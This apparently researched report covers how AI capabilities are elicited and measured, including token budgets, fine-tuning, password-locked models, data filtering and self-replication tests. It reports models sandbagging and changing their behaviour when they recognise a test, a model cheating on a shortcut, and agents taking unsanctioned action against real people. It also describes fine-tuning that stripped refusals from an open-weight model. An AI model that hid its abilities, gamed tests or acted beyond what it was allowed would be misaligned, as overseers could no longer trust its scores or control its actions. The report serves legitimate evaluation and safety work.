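AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular ran models released before and during November 2025 on their private hacking exercises, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the loop. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffolds also condensed the record of earlier steps. Older models gained comparatively little from the larger budgets, but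 recent ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In AISI's runs, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If each doubling added four percentage points, a test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would understate the success rate at 50 million by about 17 points, since the larger budget is about 4.3 doublings away (log₂ 20). A single run at AISI's limit is affordable, at about $10 on average, but ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $7,000 per model.

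The study covered only hacking, and AISI mentioned evidence that the pattern might not hold for all software engineering. In June, a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. All six models used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

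| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
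| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger token budgets can still matter in software engineering, despite the small gains there. Testers in that field already use large budgets, and the study only doubled the budget for one benchmark and raised it by about a third for the other. When AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) instead compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

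The real exception is HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack, and helps little where such feedback is weak or absent. By that reasoning, a small budget is a more serious flaw in a hacking test than in a test of medical advice. But McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold throughout, and they warn that the levelling off could be due to the scaffold or the grading as well as the subject.

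They also combined their benchmarks with existing data on how ten models did on the 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Why a capped failure is a censored observation

When a run reaches its token cap before the model solves the task, the failure shows only that the cap was too low for that run. The model might need slightly more tokens, or it might never solve the task. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The same thing happens in a medical study when some patients are still alive at the end. The researchers know that these patients lived at least as long as the study, but not how long they will live in all.

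This limits what testers can conclude from counting failures. By the rule of three, 300 independent failures put the success rate below 1%, but if every run was capped at 2.5 million tokens, that bound applies only to that cap. Testers could not learn how often the model would succeed with 50 million tokens by running more attempts at 2.5 million.

Counting censored runs as failures also lowers the estimated success rate. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 runs succeed within a million tokens, and a time limit then stops 50 of the others. The remaining 40 continue to 10 million tokens, and half of them succeed. The raw success rate is 30%. But if the 50 stopped runs were like the 40 that continued, about half of them would have succeeded too. The standard correction multiplies the chances of failing at each stage, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which gives an estimated success rate of 55% at 10 million tokens.

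The correction is valid only if the reason for stopping was unrelated to how the run was going. If the model itself had given up in those 50 runs, they would not resemble the others, and 30% would be the fairer figure. Testers therefore have to record why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues studied runs without feedback, and about a third of those on TerminalBench used up their tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, so a larger token cap alone would probably have changed little on those three benchmarks.

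Token caps affect some tasks more than others. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Tasks that take a person a minute take a model thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks take millions, and week-long tasks take billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and it may shift as models come to use fewer tokens, but it implies that a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished one AISI exercise, an attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

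The same relationship explains why fixed caps understate the abilities of newer models more. If a cap allows about an hour's worth of human work, a model that could manage ten hours appears to manage one, while a model that can't manage more than ten minutes is unaffected because it would fail the longer tasks anyway. AISI estimated how long a hacking task, measured in human time, the leading models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A laboratory that tests each new model under the same old cap may therefore measure much slower progress than has taken place.

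### One long run or several short ones

Testers can use a larger token budget for longer runs or for more runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared the same number of tokens, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 41.7% with one long run to 60.6% with ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and at most smaller budgets the single run did better because each short run had too few tokens to make progress.

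The newest models benefited less from the split. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that at the largest budgets, longer runs added less than independent attempts would have. It seems safest to try both long runs and repeated shorter ones, at least on a few tasks.

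A model can also submit several answers within one run, which helps more if it learns which are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a password works. But someone following a model's chemistry advice may have no safe way to learn which of twelve answers is correct, in which case the score overstates how useful the model would be.

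### Reading the transcripts

After all this, the model will still have failed some tasks, and testers have to separate the real failures from *spurious* ones, which AISI describes as failures that would disappear with slightly more elicitation effort. They can find out why the model failed by reading the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned.

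Spurious failures usually look odd even to a reader who knows nothing about the subject. The prompt may be missing half of the instructions, a tool may return an error every time, or the model may stop after the first step and tell the user to do the rest. The same fault tends to recur across unrelated tasks, and one repair fixes it everywhere. In a real failure, the model has working tools and tokens to spare, and keeps trying, but gets the substance wrong. For example, it may misunderstand how an encryption scheme works and repeat the mistake after a hint.

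AISI's researchers read a sample of failed runs by hand, then searched the rest for the patterns they had noticed. Besides outright refusals, they found models that worked for a while and then stopped using their tools. One of these models explained at length that the obstacle it faced was insurmountable. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold required a tool call in nearly all of them. Some reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high".

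AISI did not test which of these problems would go away with a different prompt or scaffold, so it could not tell from the transcripts alone how many of the failures were spurious. Evaluators can find out by fixing the suspected fault and running the task again. If the model then succeeds, the failure was spurious, but if it fails in the same way after several sensible fixes, there is much stronger evidence of a real limitation.

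*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes such an attempt at repair. After pilot runs went badly, the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, went through the logs by hand and asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single example and made broad changes that did not seem to address the main problems, and the improvement was limited. This points to a real weakness in the models, especially since Fable 5 made many of the same mistakes as the models it was meant to help. But one poor repair is weak evidence that no repair would work, since a skilled engineer might have done better.

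It isn't always clear whether a failure shows that a capability is missing. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. If testers tell it to hurry, it may finish that task but make careless mistakes in another. Before concluding that a capability is absent, it seems right for testers to use whichever instruction suits each kind of task, since an attacker would do the same.

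### When to stop

Testers can always try one more prompt, so they need a rule for stopping. For prompts and scaffolds, a reasonable point is when new changes no longer raise the score on the practice tasks and the failures that remain look real. For the token budget, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the success rate *y* is still rising at the cap *c*:

*g* = [*y*(*c*) − *y*(*c*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

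The result, *g*, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 40% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the test has stopped too early. Growth counts as weak when *g* is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. In a test with 355 runs (71 tasks, five runs each), 0.3 points is about one extra success, so a single lucky run can decide whether a model's growth counts as weak.

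A worse problem arises when the model has never succeeded, because its curve is then flat at zero and *g* is zero at every budget. A tester who ran the 20-hour network attack at 10 million and then 20 million tokens, and recorded only whether a model finished, would have seen a flat line. Testers can get around this by measuring partial progress, or by using somewhat easier tasks of the same kind that the model sometimes solves. If those curves are still rising, a flat line at zero on the hardest task doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger budget.

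Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds and the figure is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget where cost per success is lowest is sensible for routine testing. However, a model can do more with a larger budget, and an attacker who badly wants one particular success may be willing to spend much more.

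### What a report of failure has to state

Readers can interpret a failure only if the report gives the token budget, any limits on time or turns, the number of attempts at each task, the scaffold and tools, and whether the success rate was still rising when the limit was reached. It should also describe how the failed runs ended and whether the model received feedback on its answers. AISI observed in March 2026 that some organisations had begun to publish their limits, but that the practice was not yet consistent.

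"The model solved none of the 20 hardest tasks" could describe one attempt at each task with a million tokens and a broken browser. A usable version might read: "The model solved none of the 20 hardest tasks in ten attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and the better of two scaffolds. Of the 200 runs, 170 ended when the model repeated a wrong answer and 30 reached the token cap. On the next easiest tasks, the success rate rose by less than half a percentage point between 25 and 50 million tokens." A reader can then see that the cap cut off 15% of the failed runs, and that a larger budget would probably not have changed the result much.

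## Testing models that were never trained for the behaviour

A better prompt or a larger token budget mostly brings out what a model has already learned. But developers have rarely trained their models for the dangerous skills that testers look for. Nobody sets out to teach a general-purpose assistant to copy itself onto a rented server, for example. If the assistant fails a test of that skill, there are three ways to read the failure:

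1. The model has the skill but doesn't express it, perhaps because it refuses or because it imitates the mediocre answers common in its training text.
2. The model lacks the skill, but someone could add it cheaply with a little more training.
3. The model lacks the skill, and adding it would be expensive.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same test score before any further training. Testers can tell the two apart by fine-tuning the model on the task and recording how much training it needs.

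Suppose three models each repair 3% of the faulty programs in a test. The first reaches 60% after training on ten repaired programs. The second needs 5,000 to reach 60%, and the third is still at 8% after 5,000. The first model very probably had the skill already, the second learned it from a modest amount of training, and the third is still far from having it.

### Training as a measure of distance

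The data and computing that a model needs to acquire a skill can serve as a measure of its distance from that skill. Donoway and colleagues give one exact version, which they call excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gives to the right answer and converts it to bits, −log₂ *p*. A model guessing among four options gives the right answer a probability of ¼, which is 2 bits. Once training is over, the tester measures the average number of bits, *L*, that the model still needs on new examples. If ℓᵢ is the number of bits for the *i*th training example, the excess description length is

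EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*).

This is roughly how much useful information the model has absorbed from the examples. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2. One stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.2, so its total is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.9 bits above its final level, so its total is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. Both have the same score before and after training, but the second had about fifty times as much to learn.

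A low total doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues use simple theoretical models to show that a single example can sometimes remove much of the uncertainty about an underlying rule. They also show that a model can improve quickly at first just by learning the format of the answers. Testers can check for this format learning by training a second copy of the model on harmless questions in the same format and measuring how much its score on the dangerous task rises.

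Some experimental evidence supports using learning speed in this way. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on pairs of medical terms and their identifier codes. Early in training, the model learned 21.1% of the pairs it already partly knew per pass through the data, compared with 9.7% of the others. It had stopped learning new pairs from the partly known group by the tenth pass, but kept learning the others through the twentieth pass. The speeds differ only by a factor of about two, so it would be hard to classify a model by its learning speed without a baseline. Memorising codes is also a much simpler task than hacking.

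### Models trained to hide a skill

To check whether fine-tuning reveals skills that prompting misses, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

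For programming, the capable model was a version of DeepSeek with 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The researchers used 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve. They built similar models for competition mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole written solution contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

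The recovered skill also spread beyond the training examples. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one could restore performance on the other, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers hadn't locked were not very effective.

The demonstrations also had to be good. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password, however many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any skill at which a model surpasses the people writing the demonstrations.

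Where good demonstrations aren't available, testers can use reinforcement learning, as long as they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which gets so few problems right that there was little to reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when a model's initial success rate is close to zero, which is usually the case when testers are deciding whether a capability is absent.

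These locks are artificial, and a lock that fine-tuning put in place may be unusually easy for fine-tuning to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that had the lock from the start of their training, and found that unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though still not much. A skill that is hidden for some natural reason could be harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a second kind of lock, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers, on the assumption that this makes the skill harder to recover. Even without any training, writing the beginning of the model's answer for it recovered part of the locked skills.

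### A worked decision rule

Suppose a company plans to publish the parameters of a model that solves 3% of a set of security exercises. The company considers a score of 50% dangerous and wants to guard against attackers with up to $1 million to spend. It fine-tunes copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 solved exercises, keeps the test exercises out of the training data, and adds reinforcement learning if the budget allows. As a positive control, it runs the same procedure on a password-locked model.

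| Result of fine-tuning | Reading | Who could use the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches 50% with at most 100 examples, and training on the format alone doesn't explain the gain | Present but not expressed | Possibly anyone who finds the right prompt |
| It reaches 50% with more examples, for less than $1 million | Absent but cheap to add | Anyone able to retrain the model |
| It stays below 50% at $1 million, and the procedure unlocked the locked model | Absent and costly to add | Only attackers with more money or better methods |
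| It stays below 50%, and the procedure failed on the locked model | No conclusion | Unknown |

If the model reaches 50% after 3,000 examples, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs half an hour to write each solution, the examples cost $150,000. Computing adds $2,000, for a total of $152,000. The skill is absent but cheap to add, so the model's inability to do the task doesn't justify publishing it. The total would fall to about $2,000 if someone posted 3,000 solved exercises online. Estimates that include only computing omit what may be the largest cost, and the one most likely to disappear.

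The cut-off of 100 examples is a judgement. It should probably be higher for tasks with short answers, because the locked models needed a few hundred examples on multiple-choice questions they could already answer. The rule is also stricter than necessary for a company that keeps the parameters private. Such a company can release a model that would need little training to gain the missing skill, but it shouldn't assume that the next version will lack the skill too.

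### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

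Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0%, and the model could keep its general abilities. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the original model had scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the full biology training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability, so the original score of zero was largely due to refusals that hid ability the model already had.

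For biology, they trained gpt-oss using reinforcement learning, with a web browser and a mix of public and internal question sets. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. It still fell short of the experts. On the company's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two scored about the same.

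For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on harder, professional ones. Its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. They also tested it on five simulated networks, and all the models, including o3, failed every time unless they had hints. Other methods, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers extrapolated from repeated attempts and estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 tries per exercise.

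OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below this level, so a retrained gpt-oss that was mostly weaker than o3 was probably below it too. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

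This is much better evidence than a failed test of the original model, but it gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds and didn't train the model further on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

Their account of the hacking failures also gives a reason not to extend the finding to later models. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security. It already had extensive training in general work of this kind, so a little more training on hacking didn't help much. Developers work hard to fix these general weaknesses because ordinary customers care about them, and a later model could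 become much better at hacking as a side effect.

### Leaving the material out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing related material from its training text before the first training run. They hope that anyone who wants the model to have the skill would then have to teach it from scratch. Whether this works depends partly on how strong the filter is. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

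In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered versions. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options.

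O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training run, usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning far better, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. But when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. A model without the knowledge may therefore still do well with a search tool, although an attacker could then also search without the model.

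In a University of Oxford statement (2025), a co-author of the study said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The low cost of the attack suggests a weaker conclusion. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate that one of the full fine-tuning runs took nearly 10 hours on a single advanced chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. They estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. An attacker could therefore probably afford 10,000 steps easily, even though that is a lot compared with earlier safeguards.

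Filters can also leave part of the skill in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Filtering cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. For example, if the original model had scored 55% where guessing would get 25%, the filtered one would score about 45%, which is still above guessing.

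Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran their own experiments on protein language models. These learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

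Filtered and unfiltered models predicted missing amino acids in non-viral proteins almost equally well. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, and the gap widened as models got larger because the unfiltered ones improved faster. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124. Most of this drop came from a single family, the retroviruses.

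The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins left out of their training data. Even the largest model needed only $47 to $79 of computing to match its unfiltered version at predicting missing amino acids. This took under 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. In its October 2026 summary of the work, AISI called the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

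Larger models took more computing to restore. They learned faster from each step of fine-tuning but had a larger gap to close. On this measure, the model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing as the one with 150 million. If the same growth held for another twentyfold increase in size, restoring the model would still cost only a few thousand dollars. This is a crude extrapolation, since the researchers trained just one model in each condition and tested a single family of models.

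An attacker may get part of the gain from fine-tuning without the forbidden data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the threat-related knowledge. Related but permitted data probably matters more than additional training in itself, so testers should include such data when they estimate what an attack would require.

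Fine-tuning also takes expertise, which AI systems have started to supply. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no expertise in biology who used Claude Code, a programming agent, to retrain Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences. Evo 2's developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The user added human-infecting viruses back in a weekend, and Claude Code never refused. GovAI thinks the risk from the retrained model is most likely low, since other public models already outperform it. But a finding that a skill is hard to add to a model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because attackers can get better help.

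None of these experiments measured the ability to cause harm. Predicting the effect of a mutation or answering questions about virology is a small part of making a weapon, so cheaply recovering a model's performance on these tests doesn't mean that anyone could build a weapon for $80.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals the skill or teaches it

One objection to fine-tuning as a test is that it may create the skill it is meant to detect. It almost certainly did so, at least in part, in the protein experiments, because the researchers had removed the relevant data. With enough examples, testers could teach a model nearly anything a model of its size can learn, so no model would ever pass the test. A company could end up restricting a useful product over something no customer could get it to do. Greenblatt and colleagues themselves define a capability as something a reasonable prompt can bring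 out, which excludes a skill that appears only after fine-tuning.

"The model can do this after $80 of training" is a different finding from "the model can do this", so a report should give the price. It also helps to put a weaker model through the same training. If the weaker model learns just as fast, most of the ability probably came from the training examples.

For forecasting, though, both latent skills and skills that training could add matter. Developers continue to train their models after release, and the next version may learn the skill directly or pick it up from similar training, as a model trained for sales could become more persuasive. A skill that takes a hundred examples and a few dollars to add is unlikely to stay missing for long, even if the current model doesn't have it in latent form.

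Whether a skill is latent or has to be taught still affects how it might appear. A latent skill can emerge suddenly when somebody finds a better prompt, and every user then has access to it. Teaching a skill requires data and a decision to train on it, which Donoway and colleagues describe as a higher and more predictable barrier. A company that controls access to its model therefore has more warning of a taught skill, as long as it tests the model again after its own training runs.

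### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down, so testers have looked for this ability since at least 2023, when they examined GPT-4 before its release. They found the model ineffective at replicating on its own, but they had no version fine-tuned for the task, so the result left open whether a fine-tuned version could do it.

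Without such a version, the testers couldn't tell how much training it would have taken to add the missing skills.

AISI has since tested successive models on tasks that are part of self-replication. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Transformer's news article on AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that point. The models had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources.

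Both findings can be true, because a model has to complete every necessary step to replicate. If there were six independent steps and a model completed each 60% of the time, it would complete all six only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). A model can also have a high average and still never complete one of the steps. Suppose it succeeds at four of five steps 90% of the time and always fails the fifth. It averages 72% but never replicates. If a later model also does the fifth step 90% of the time, the average rises only to 90%, while the chance of completing the whole task goes from zero to 59% (0.9⁵). Anyone relying on AISI's 2025 judgement would therefore do better to track the steps that models were failing than the average. Those steps are also the best ones to test with fine-tuning, since the cost of that fine-tuning would show how easily someone could remove the last obstacle.

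The rise from under 5% to over 60% shows that the early failures were a poor guide to later models, at least on the component tasks. Because the figures come from different models, they don't show how GPT-4 would have done with special training.

Transformer also reports that AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This describes what models tend to do unprompted, which a user could change by instructing a model to replicate. Even without such an instruction, the lack of spontaneous attempts may be weak protection. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The disclosure concerned hacking, not self-replication, but it makes it harder to assume that models will never attempt what nobody asked them to do.

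## Checking whether the model recognised the test or held back

Even with a good scaffold, a large token budget and some fine-tuning, a test score reflects only how the model behaved during the test. Suppose testers ask a model a hard question about toxic chemicals and don't get the right answer. If the model does know the answer, there are three common explanations:

- Refusal: the model declines to answer, or stops trying.
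- *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it: the model notices signs of a test and gives the response it expects the testers to want.
- *Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test: the model gives a wrong answer although it could have given the right one.

Recognising a test and holding back, or sandbagging, can occur separately. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, and it can sandbag because a user told it to, whether or not it has recognised the test. Sandbagging could also result from a training mistake. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that if developers train a model only against open refusals, it may learn to underperform without saying so.

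Refusals are usually easy to see in a transcript. Testers can tell that a model recognised the test only if it mentions this or its behaviour changes. A deliberately poor answer (sandbagging) may look just like an honest mistake.

### How well models recognise tests

According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts in 2025, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. All nine models guessed "test" too often, so a model may also change its behaviour with a real user it mistakes for a tester.

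Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, rose in Chinese models from near zero to close to the level of American models within months. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at spotting made-up data and inconsistent replies from tools.

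One remedy, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), is to have a new model continue conversations that people had with earlier models. Models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The method suits common behaviour better than dangerous capabilities, because few ordinary conversations include a serious attempt at something like attacking a power station.

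### What the model takes the test to be measuring

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse when they knew that someone was watching. The researchers gave six models long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle, and recorded whether it responded properly. They then looked for comparable decisions in real use. According to the news site Infobae, these came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

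All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, their reasoning referred to being in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

The models' performance depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, perhaps because it mistook a genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts to test whether this effect was causal. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised performance substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

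Readers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by always adjusting a score in the same direction. Suppose a model respects warnings 46% of the time in a test. Gaps like those in the study would put its rate in real use between 56% and 83%, but a reader who assumes that models behave better when tested would expect a rate below 46%.

The study measured safety behaviour, not capability, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones, but similar errors seem possible in capability tests. A model may hold back if it thinks a hacking exercise is testing whether it will refuse, or break the rules if it thinks only the final answer counts. OpenAI also reports that models which scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore rank models even if its absolute scores are wrong, but concluding that a capability is absent usually depends on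 the absolute score.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that said the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

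### Ten ways to look for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, password-locked like Greenblatt and colleagues' models. The other three didn't sandbag, though two of them had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase and another 80 for a second, in which it could also fine-tune the models.

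The researchers examined ten methods in all:

| Method | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for mistakes that seem deliberate | Missed one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting | Try many prompts and look for surprising gains | Unreliable, since benign models gained too |
| User persona attacks | Have the model write the prompts it expects to receive, and look for admissions | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than benign models |
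| Deception probes | Train a simple classifier to spot signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagger, but quirks set off false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Do the same for signs of sandbagging | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing* | Add noise to the internal activity and see whether scores rise | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Break the internal activity into features that people can inspect | Some promising signs, but possible false alarms |
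| Training on the tested task | Fine-tune on one correct demonstration | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but some benign models improved too |
| Training on a different task | Fine-tune on one task and test on another | Worked on the model that sandbagged broadly, not on the selective one |
| Anti-refusal training | Train the model not to refuse | No gain in either sandbagger |

*The researchers tried these only after they knew which models were sandbagging.

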